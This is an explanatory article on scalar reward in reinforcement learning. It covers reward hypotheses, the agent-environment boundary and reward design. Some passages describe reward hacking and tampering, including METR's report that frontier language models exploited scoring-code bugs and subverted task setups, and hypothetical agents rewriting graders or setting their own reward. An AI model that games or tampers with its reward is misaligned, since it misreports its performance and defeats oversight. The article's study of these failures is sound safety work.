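# Scalar Reward as the Goal of a Learning Agent, and Why the Agent Must Not Control It

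## What a reward signal is and where it comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each action. Nobody shows it the correct actions, but it gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher numbers. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train language models.

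The term "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of animal learning, where it means an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Edward Thorndike stated the principle in 1911 as the "Law of Effect". Most of the field's current vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, published in 1998, with a second edition in 2018. Sutton and Barto began the work behind it at the University of Massachusetts in 1979, starting from the idea of a learning system "that wants something".

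### The loop and the return

Sutton and Barto divide a problem into an agent, which chooses actions and learns, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

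The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the 2018 edition, defines it with a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible rewards and one function, p(s′, r | s, a). The function gives the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the designer must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future.

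The chapter's running example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

| Charge | Action | Next charge | Probability | Expected reward |
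|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | α | cans found per search |
| high | search | low | 1 − α | cans found per search |
| low | search | low | β | cans found per search |
| low | search | high, after rescue | 1 − β | −3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | cans received per wait |
| low | wait | low | 1 | cans received per wait |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Usually each step of delay shrinks a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that

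G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + ...

Suppose γ is 0.9, every successful search finds one can, and the run stops after four actions. An agent that always searches might see its battery drop to low on the first search, last through the second and run out on the third. The robot is then rescued and searches once more. The rewards are 1, 1, −3 and 1, and the return is 1 + 0.9 − 2.43 + 0.729 = 0.199. An agent that recharges as soon as the battery is low might receive 1, 0, 1 and 1, for a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539, although the agent that always searches is ahead after two steps. Because the battery behaves randomly, a single run is weak evidence of which policy is better. The agent's objective is therefore the expected return, the average over all the runs its policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal can be expressed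 as maximizing expected return.

### Where the agent ends

Both editions of the textbook count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The boundary between the two is seldom the outer surface of a machine. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, as do an animal's muscles and skeleton. The can-collecting robot's battery is inside the robot, but the agent cannot set its charge at will, so the battery and its gauge are outside the agent. The positions of a robot's limbs are also outside the agent, because it controls only the commands it sends to them.

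An agent's knowledge does not change the boundary between it and its environment. An agent may fully know how its rewards depend on its actions and still face a hard problem, much as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it. Some problems have no single correct boundary. For example, a designer can define a driver's actions as muscle twitches, pressure on the pedals, torque at the tires or the choice of a destination.

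Rewards always count as outside the agent, even when a computer inside the robot calculates them. In their section on goals, Sutton and Barto explain in the 1998 edition that an agent should have imperfect control over its ultimate goal and should not be able to "simply decree that the reward has been received". The 2018 edition drops this passage from that section but keeps a shorter argument in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. If the can-collecting agent had one more action, "set the reward to 1,000", its best policy would be to take that action forever, whether or not there were any cans to collect.

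The rule does not by itself stop the agent from controlling its reward. It puts the reward computation in the environment, which the agent's actions can affect. Saying that the agent cannot change the reward *arbitrarily* rules out a single action that sets the reward directly, but not a series of ordinary actions that lets the agent alter the program computing it. An engineer who draws the boundary between agent and environment correctly is still only assuming that the reward is out of the agent's control, and has to build the machine so that the assumption holds.

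### The critic inside the body, and Goldberg's objection

For animals and robots, *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) divides the environment into an external part, outside the organism, and an internal part, inside the organism but outside the learning agent. The internal part includes a critic, which turns states into reward signals. The reward therefore comes from within the organism, whereas the usual diagram, which shows it coming from the environment, suggests a trainer handing out treats. A pat on the head reaches the organism as a sensation, which the critic converts into a number. Water produces a different signal in a thirsty animal than in one that has just drunk, and recalling a memory can produce a signal without any outside event.

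Barto distinguishes rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals, which a brain produces. Experiments by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954 showed that a reward signal can occur without a reward. Animals that lacked nothing would work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. This distinction doesn't change the mathematics of the Markov decision process, but it means that "outside the agent" no longer implies "outside the body". In a robot, for example, the part that computes the reward signal may be on the same circuit board as the part that learns.

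The critic's rule must also come from somewhere. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual diagram "seriously misleading" as a guide to animals and name evolution as the source. They simulated the process in a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, let agents learn under each for 75,000 steps, and compared the agents' fitness. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst was not part of the fitness score. Functions based only on hunger did worse. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from these experiments that an agent's goal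 should not always match its designer's, because a learner with limited time and information may get closer to what the designer wants by pursuing something else.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg makes the more basic objection that the world contains events but no rewards. In Goldberg's view, when a can drops into a bin or an opponent resigns, the agent itself interprets the event as good. This makes the reward computation part of the agent, whereas Barto moves it into the body but keeps it outside the agent.

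Cognitive scientists have had similar doubts about an external reward function. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask how such a function could be designed for a biological system, and review theories in which animals instead track their current and desired internal states. Even Sutton and Barto, for agents that see only part of the world, have the environment emit only observations and assume that the reward is a known function of each observation. It is still an open question what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people, and de Font-Reaulx (2026) starts from that question in *Evidentialism about Reward*.

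Goldberg's objection seems right about where value judgments come from, but the system still needs a boundary between the agent and the reward. An agent that could change how it interprets events as freely as it chooses actions could interpret every event as a success. Some part of the system has to keep the interpretation fixed while another part learns. If "agent" means only the part that chooses and learns, the interpretation is still outside the agent. The objection does point to a weakness, because if the reward is an interpretation of observations, whoever controls the observations also controls the reward.

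### Three meanings of "reward", and two ways to go wrong

In an engineered system, a person writes the rule or trains a model to supply it, and "reward" can then refer to different things. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses "intended reward" for the reward that would encourage the task the designer has in mind. The implemented reward function, typically a computer program, turns information about the world into a number. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent.

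The can-collecting robot shows how the intended reward, the implemented reward function and the observed reward can differ. In the 1998 textbook, the robot gets a reward for each can "collected (and confirmed as empty)". Suppose a scale under the bin does the confirming, with a program that adds 1 whenever a light object lands. This usually matches the intended reward, but if a paper cup lands on the scale, the implemented function rewards something the designer did not want. If a fault then garbles the number on its way to the agent, the observed reward, which is all the agent learns from, differs from what the program computed.

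Reward hacking means getting high reward by any means other than doing the intended task. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and still lose the game. In this case, the reward function works exactly as its designer wrote it.

Reward tampering, sometimes called wireheading, is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent changes the reward function, its inputs or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues give a hypothetical example based on a real bug in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves in the game. An agent rewarded by the score could use the bug to set its score to any value.

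Whether reward hacking counts as tampering depends on what the designer assumed. For the reward function itself, Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, such as the agent leaving the source code alone. The agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. Identifying tampering with the function's inputs requires a similar judgment about which influences are inappropriate. A robot that repeatedly lifts the same can out of the bin and drops it back in is exploiting a bad rule. It might look much the same from a distance if it leaned on the scale with its gripper, but that would be tampering, because it would feed the rule false information.

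In 2021 Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents of the time could not tamper seriously. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described more recent behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Language models from several developers had reached impossibly high scores on test tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. The models seemed to understand what users wanted, since they disavowed such strategies when asked. A language model's implemented reward function is often called a grader, and it may be a suite of tests or a second model acting as judge. Finding an answer that the grader wrongly accepts is ordinary reward hacking, while rewriting the grader is tampering.

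### Reward as an objective and as a training signal

How an agent might come to tamper depends partly on the job that the reward does inside it. In a planner, the reward is a quantity to predict and maximise. Barto, in a handbook article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, shows how little looking ahead this can take. Write V*(s) for the highest expected return available from state s. A planner that knows V* and has an accurate model of what each action does next can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest expected value of

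r + γV*(s′),

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. Such an agent can evaluate actions that it has never tried. If its model covers the scale under the bin, and predicts that pressure on the scale raises the reward, leaning on the scale will come out as a good plan without any practice.

Reward can also serve as a training signal, a number used to change the agent after it has acted. High reward strengthens the behaviour that preceded it and low reward weakens it, as in Thorndike's law of effect. The number is a measure of how good the action was, and doesn't directly show which action would have been best.

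Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, is a simple method of this sort. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After every step it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′. The step size η is a small positive number. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the return and its previous one.

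Suppose the can-collecting robot has a low battery early in training, and its table gives 0.50 for searching and 0.40 for recharging. It searches, and the battery dies. The reward is −3, and the rescued robot is back at high charge, where its best entry is 2. With γ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, the bracket comes to −3 + 1.8 − 0.5 = −1.7, so the entry for searching falls by 0.17 to 0.33. Recharging now has the higher estimate, so the agent will recharge the next time the battery is low, unless it is exploring.

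The −3 is used only to update the table. The agent consults the table to choose its next action, so once training is over, an engineer could unplug the reward channel without changing anything the agent does. Behaviour learned this way reflects what past rewards strengthened, and the agent need not represent the reward itself. An agent with only such a table cannot foresee that leaning on the scale will increase its reward. It has to lean on the scale by accident during training and receive the high number, which then strengthens the habit.

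Real systems mix the two roles. An entry in a Q-table is a prediction of return, and an agent can learn a model of its environment by trial and error and then plan with it. We therefore cannot tell whether a system pursues reward as a goal just from knowing that it was trained on reward.

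## Deciding whether a goal can be written as one number

A designer who uses reward has to express the whole goal as one number, whether the reward serves as an objective or as a training signal. The reward hypothesis, which Sutton first posted on a web page in 2004, is that this is always possible. Researchers treated it as a working assumption for years, but since 2019 several groups have tried to settle it by proof. Their theorems show that many goals can be expressed this way but some ordinary ones cannot.

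### "Reward is enough" and its critics

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, go further and propose that intelligence itself, with abilities such as perception, language and social skill, arises from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell dirty plates from clean ones and encourage small children to make less mess. The evidence from an actual machine comes from AlphaZero, a program whose only reward at Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

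The claim that "reward is enough" does not depend on the reward hypothesis. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce much the same abilities, so their claim requires only that some suitable goals can be written as one number. The reward hypothesis requires this of every goal, so a single goal with no reward function would refute it without refuting "reward is enough".

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that an agent usually has several objectives at once, and that adding them up with fixed weights rules out some of the possible trade-offs. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. A designer who wants a decent amount of both would choose (4, 4). With a weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, that policy scores 4 whatever w is, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so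 no weighting selects the balanced policy. An agent that tossed a coin between the other two would average (5, 5), but each run would still score 0 on either speed or safety.

Vamplew and colleagues add that a single number gives an agent little information for adapting when priorities change. An agent that keeps separate estimates for speed and safety can switch to new weights almost at once. They also think it unwise to build a general AI on scalar reward, even if it would work, because it risks unsafe or unethical behaviour. Their biological argument, that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, is weaker because separate signals may still feed into one total. In grid-world experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto, the best reward function scored hunger and thirst together in a single number.

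Other critics object to reward maximisation itself. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces the idea to the economists' *Homo economicus* and to radical behaviourism. A forum post with the same title uses the example of designing a songbird's brain. A reward for how good the song sounds would teach the bird to sing, but it would also affect how the bird decides to divide its time between practising and looking for food.

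### The conditions a preference must meet

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask when a reward can represent a given set of preferences. They define a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some time. Because the agent and its environment may behave randomly, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. A designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onward, the first policy always produces the better gamble.

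Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward and a discount can represent such a ranking if and only if it meets five conditions. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
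- Independence: a preference between A and B survives when the same chance of C is mixed into both. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Together these give every history h a utility u(h), and the designer ranks gambles by their expected utility. The agent's reward for a step t that follows a history h can then be the resulting increase in utility, u(h, then t) − u(h). But this reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so whoever calculates it needs a complete memory.

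The usual kind of reward depends only on the latest step, and the literature calls it a Markov reward. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a condition named temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two histories. The preference between them may keep its strength, shrink or vanish, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that is the same for every pair of histories, but it may not reverse. Utility then takes the form

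u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the familiar discounted return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

Limits on averages break independence. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while keeping its average safety score at zero or above. A fast run makes one delivery and scores −1 for safety, and a careful run makes none and scores +1. Always going fast violates the limit, so the designer prefers an even mixture of fast and careful runs, which averages half a delivery and a safety score of 0. Mixing each option half and half with careful runs turns "always fast" into an even mixture, and the even mixture into one fast run in four. Both now meet the limit, so the designer's preference reverses in favor of the option that began as "always fast", which makes twice as many deliveries.

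The same goal violates continuity. An even mixture of fast and careful runs only just meets the limit, and it is better than an idle, safe robot. Any increase in the chance of an unsafe run, however small, makes the mixture worse than the idle robot, and there is no point in between where the two are equally good.

Bowling and colleagues count this partly against the goal. Under a limit on the average, the robot's right speed today can depend on how careful it would have been on days that never happened. They find this hard to defend. Their complaint is fair, but engineers and regulators do set limits on averages, and a designer who has to respect one needs a way to state it.

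### Tasks with no Markov reward

Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had begun from behaviour. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows the environment and has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who has to pick up the task from rewards. The set of states is fixed in advance, and the reward can depend only on the state, the action and the next state. Alice can state her task in any of three forms:

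- A set of acceptable policies. Each policy in the set must have a higher expected return from the start state than any policy outside it.
- An ordering of policies, which may be partial. On a grid with a goal and a fire, reaching the goal might beat standing still, which beats walking into the fire.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are histories of a fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

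Abel and colleagues prove that each form includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One of their examples is "always move in the same direction", and a corridor with two forks shows the difficulty. The robot turns left or right at the first fork and reaches the second either way. The rewards for turning left at the first and second forks are x₁ and x₂, and the rewards for turning right are y₁ and y₂.

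| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| left, left | x₁ + γx₂ |
| right, right | y₁ + γy₂ |
| left, right | x₁ + γy₂ |
| right, left | y₁ + γx₂ |

The returns of the two consistent policies have the same sum as the returns of the two mixed ones. If both consistent policies are optimal, each with return V, then the returns of the mixed policies also sum to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so each equals V. Any reward that makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal therefore makes zigzagging optimal too. Even if the consistent policies have different returns, they cannot both have higher returns than both mixed policies, because the two sums are equal.

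The task of turning the same way at two forks violates temporal γ-indifference. The designer wants a left turn to be followed by another left, and a right turn by another right. So whichever turn the designer prefers at the second fork considered alone, one of the possible first turns reverses that preference.

A reward can express some tasks only if Alice allows acceptable policies to have different returns. Suppose she accepts any policy that turns left at least once. If "left, left", "left, right" and "right, left" all have the same return, then by the arithmetic in the table, "right, right" must have it too. But a reward of 1 for each left turn gives all three acceptable policies a higher return than "right, right", with "left, left" getting the highest.

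The additivity that rules out some tasks also lets Alice use a linear program to find a reward function for the rest. For each policy, she calculates how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later visits. For "left, left", she gets 1 for a left turn at the first fork and γ for a left turn at the second. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the unknown reward for that action in that state, so requiring one policy to have a higher return than another gives a linear inequality. The linear program searches for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible margin. If that margin is above zero, the rewards express the task. Otherwise, no reward function can.

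For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in the action taken in a single state. Any other policy can be improved to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, and this sequence of changes must include one of those single-state variants. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the input if rewards can take any value. If Alice must choose them from a short fixed list, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The input can also be very large, since ten states with four actions each allow more than a million deterministic policies.

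To see how common these failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The proportions probably depend on the environments chosen, but the result shows that inexpressible tasks are not limited to a few contrived cases.

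They also tested a reward that the algorithm had designed. The robot had to cross a small grid with a goal and a fire, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire, and Q-learning quickly found one of them with the designed reward. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. So a reward that seems the obvious choice for a task may actually specify a slightly different task.

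### Several objectives, risk and what the agent could do

Randomly drawn sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want from a machine. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined goals that designers might plausibly have. They set a demanding standard, requiring the reward to rank all policies as the designer would. If a task is just one deterministic policy, some reward always expresses it, such as one that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate ask for a full ranking because training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

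When there are several objectives, they prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the designer's ranking of policies only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does so. Apart from trivial cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express a goal of putting one objective strictly ahead of another, judging a policy by its worst objective, counting how many targets it meets, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. For example, a robot that serves two offices might have the goal of doing as well as possible by the worse-served one. Where it should go next may depend on which office it has neglected so far, which a reward based on the current state alone cannot reflect. For a goal with strict priorities, putting a very large weight on the top priority often selects the right policy in a known environment, but the resulting reward will still rank some other policies wrongly.

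Risk aversion is subject to a similar limit. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Expected return favours the gamble by 5.5 to 5. Economists describe caution with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root, which values the certain 5 at about 2.24 and the gamble at about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return. If two reward functions rank every possible history alike, and the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Such rescaling leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

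Whether a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which Silver and colleagues had listed among the things it can represent, depends largely on the environment. The proof that it cannot covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each end point, so the end point identifies the path the agent took, and the designer can give any function of the total as a reward on arrival.

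Skalse and Abate's last group is modal goals, which concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state. For a robot in a particular building, a designer can write an ordinary reward for this goal by listing every place the robot could not get back from and penalising it for going there. If someone then fits a door that locks behind the robot, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward captures a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal never depended on what was possible. They add that drawing up such a list defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent cope with surroundings that nobody has mapped.

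*The Reward Hypothesis is False* is a workshop paper on the same groups of goals. Whether its title is correct depends on what the reward has to achieve. The hypothesis holds if a designer only needs one chosen deterministic policy to be optimal in a known environment, but it fails if the reward has to rank every policy correctly using a set of states that someone else has fixed.

### Adding memory to the state

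When a goal depends on the past, the standard fix is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. In the corridor, the designer replaces the state "second fork" with two states, "second fork after a left turn" and "second fork after a right turn", and gives a reward of 1 for repeating the first turn. Both consistent paths now have a return of γ, and the zigzag paths have a return of 0.

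Engineers often do this with a reward machine, which runs alongside the environment, moves between a few internal states when certain events occur, and bases the reward on its current state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an ordering with the same either-or structure as the corridor task, and proves that reward machines can express it but Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually reach A", can also express this ordering, but it cannot express some other orderings that Markov rewards can.

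Expressing risk aversion requires a state that includes a running total of what the agent has collected. The reward at each step can then be the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. Without discounting, an agent that collects 4 and then 5 receives rewards of 2 and then 1, which add up to 3, the square root of 9. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues that develops this kind of "stock-augmented" decision-making, which allows goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

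Adding memory increases the number of states. In a corridor with twenty forks, the goal "always turn the same way" requires remembering only the direction of the first turn, which raises the number of states from 20 to 39. A goal that depended on every earlier turn would need 1,048,575 states, and an agent with a Q-table would have to learn the entries for each one separately. The reward also depends on the memory, so the designer has to keep the agent from tampering with that too.

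It is therefore useful to find the smallest memory that a goal requires. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies this problem for preferences that may depend on the full history. It gives conditions under which such preferences have a recursive form, with the value of a history built up one period at a time, and uses that form to reduce the history to a smaller state.

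Memory fixes failures of temporal γ-indifference and little else. If a goal violates independence or continuity, the violation is in how it ranks gambles over whole histories, and recording more of each history does not change that ranking. A record of where a robot has been also does not show whether it could have got back. For these goals, a designer has to give up the single Markov reward or accept an approximation. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal goals.

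Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that dropping the continuity axiom leads to utilities with several components instead of one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for decision processes in which these components have a strict order of priority. Abel and Ho say that constrained and strictly prioritised goals go beyond Markov reward, but they leave open which axioms a general theory of goals should adopt.

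### Checking a goal before writing the reward

Suppose an office manager wants the can-collecting robot to gather as many cans as possible, keep spills below one a week on average, alternate between two floors and never go anywhere it cannot get back from. The designer can test this goal before writing any code by describing pairs of possible weeks to the manager and asking which is better.

The manager may have no idea how to compare some outcomes, such as ten more cans and one more annoyed colleague, which is different from finding them equally good. A reward function will settle the comparison anyway. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five conditions, including completeness, even where values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable. If the manager has no view, the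 designer should at least know which numbers the designer made up.

To handle the spills, the designer can ask the manager whether some number of extra cans would make up for one more spill. If so, a fixed penalty per spill may be enough. If the manager instead insists on the weekly average as a hard limit, the goal has the same structure as the delivery robot's, and the designer needs a method that handles constraints directly.

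Preferences over gambles need a separate check. Many people prefer a certain prize to a larger, slightly risky one, but switch to the larger prize when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. This is a form of the Allais paradox. It violates the independence axiom, so adding a running total to the state will not let one number capture these preferences. If a manager simply values the hundredth can less than the first, applying a curve to the total is enough.

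To find out whether the goal needs memory, the designer can describe two moments that look identical to the robot but have different pasts, and ask whether the robot should do the same thing in both. In the example of the two floors it should not, so the state has to include the floor the robot visited last. Words such as "able", "could" and "cannot" in the goal's description suggest a modal goal. Such a goal requires either a reliable map of the building or an algorithm that can determine what is reachable without one.

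If the environment is small enough to write out in full, Abel and colleagues' linear program can check the result. The designer should run it on every floor plan the robot may encounter, and on all of them together, because a task can have a reward that works in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

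## Choosing between rewards and penalties

After expressing a goal as a single number, a designer must still decide whether to reward the agent for doing well or penalize it for doing badly. For example, a robot in a maze could get +1 for escaping or −1 for every step it spends inside. The two approaches often have the same effect, but they differ when the agent's actions can end the task or cut off the information behind the reward. An agent that receives nothing scores zero, which is worse than earning a reward but better than incurring a penalty.

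### Costs, rewards and constants

Engineers who plan routes for robots usually minimise a total cost, such as time or energy. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026), every action has a cost of zero or more, and the robot incurs no further cost once it stops at its goal. To turn this into a reinforcement learning problem, the designer makes each reward the negative of the cost. If policy A costs 7 in total and policy B costs 9, their returns are −7 and −9, so A ranks first either way. Q-learning also works directly on costs if the agent uses the smallest entry for the next state instead of the largest. In golf, a reward of −1 per stroke makes the value of a ball's position equal to minus the number of strokes still needed. Georgiev and colleagues prefer costs because an engineer can measure time and energy, whereas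 people often tune rewards until the behaviour looks right.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. Adding the same number c to every reward is also harmless in a continuing task, which goes on without end. Every policy's return rises by

c + γc + γ²c + ... = c/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and c at 2, every policy gains 20 and the ranking stays as it was.

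In an episodic task, the agent collects c only until the episode ends. Without discounting, a policy whose episodes last T steps gains an extra cT, so a positive c favours long episodes and a negative c favours short ones. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Adding c to those zeros as well would make the shift harmless again, but an agent normally gets no reward after the episode ends.

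Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with an exit 10 steps away and a pit 1 step away. Reaching either ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling into the pit adds a penalty of P. Without discounting, walking to the exit returns −10 and jumping into the pit returns −1 − P, so the robot should jump whenever P is below 9. A designer might set P to 5, thinking that five times the step penalty is severe. The table gives the returns for that value of P, before and after the designer adds 2 to the reward for every step.

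| Policy | Each step −1 | Each step +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the exit | −10 | 10 |
| Jump into the pit | −6 | −4 |
| Never finish | −∞ | +∞ |

With the original penalties, the robot jumps into the pit. With the constant added, it does best by wandering forever, avoiding both the exit and the pit. Raising the pit penalty P above 9 solves the original problem in this corridor, but an exit 30 steps away requires a penalty above 29. The designer has to set the pit penalty according to the longest trip the robot might face, or reduce the step penalty. With a step penalty of 0.1, any pit penalty above 0.9 is enough for the 10-step corridor.

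Discounting makes the return from wandering finite but doesn't remove the problem. An agent that collects r on every step forever has a return of r/(1 − γ). Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat point out in *Reward function and initial values* that the reward for reaching the goal must be greater than this, or the agent will avoid the goal. With γ at 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, the goal reward must be greater than 10. With a penalty of 1 per step, the bound is −10, so a goal reward of 0 is enough.

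### Agents that prefer to stop

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a similar result for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment. They begin with a version that already knows its environment. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards and so takes no more actions. The agent values an action by its expected return. After certain death, every possible reward has probability zero, so the expected return is zero, even though no one assigned a reward to dying.

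So if all rewards are zero or more, and some available action has a positive value, the agent never chooses an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Moving rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

A designer can undo the effect by adding an explicit death state to the agent's model and choosing a reward for it. Martin and colleagues also consider using the effect, by giving an agent negative rewards so that it would destroy itself once it became competent enough. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, since it might not choose a safe way to do it.

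No computer can run these agents, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. Even in theory, the result is less clear-cut for the version of AIXI that must learn about its environment. It observes only histories in which it survived, so it becomes increasingly confident that its course is safe, even when each step carries a real risk. The sign of the reward then has less influence, because the agent gives death almost no probability. The corridor robot is better evidence for everyday design, because adding up its rewards is enough to make it prefer the pit.

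### When the end of the task is the failure

The designer wants a short episode in the corridor but a long one in pole balancing, where a cart moves back and forth along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The attempt fails if the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the end of the track. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used this task in a well-known 1983 paper, with a reward of −1 on failure and 0 at all other times.

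This reward works only with a discount, which makes a failure count for less the later it comes. Without a discount, an episode that ends in failure has a return of −1 whether the pole stays up for five steps or five thousand. If every policy eventually fails, they all earn the same return, and the agent has no reason to balance the pole.

Adding 1 to every reward fixes the task. The agent then gets +1 for each step the pole stays up and 0 when it falls, so the return is the number of steps before failure. Sutton and Barto recommend this reward when each attempt is a separate episode.

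*Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise in which a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement after training for a while, because every escape has a return of 1, however long it takes. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives −1 for each step inside the maze and 0 for the step that escapes, so a faster escape has a higher return. As a rule, each step should have a positive reward if the episode ends in failure and a negative reward if it ends in success.

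### Finding the goal in the first place

A penalty for each step also affects how long the agent takes to find the exit. Earlier researchers had concluded that a Q-learning agent with no prior knowledge might need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the environment. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a simple change to the reward, such as adding this penalty, avoids the exponential growth.

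Suppose every entry in the Q-table starts at 0. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, all entries stay at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it moves at random. If every step instead gives a reward of -1, trying an action lowers its entry below 0. Untried actions still have the higher value of 0, so the agent tries those next.

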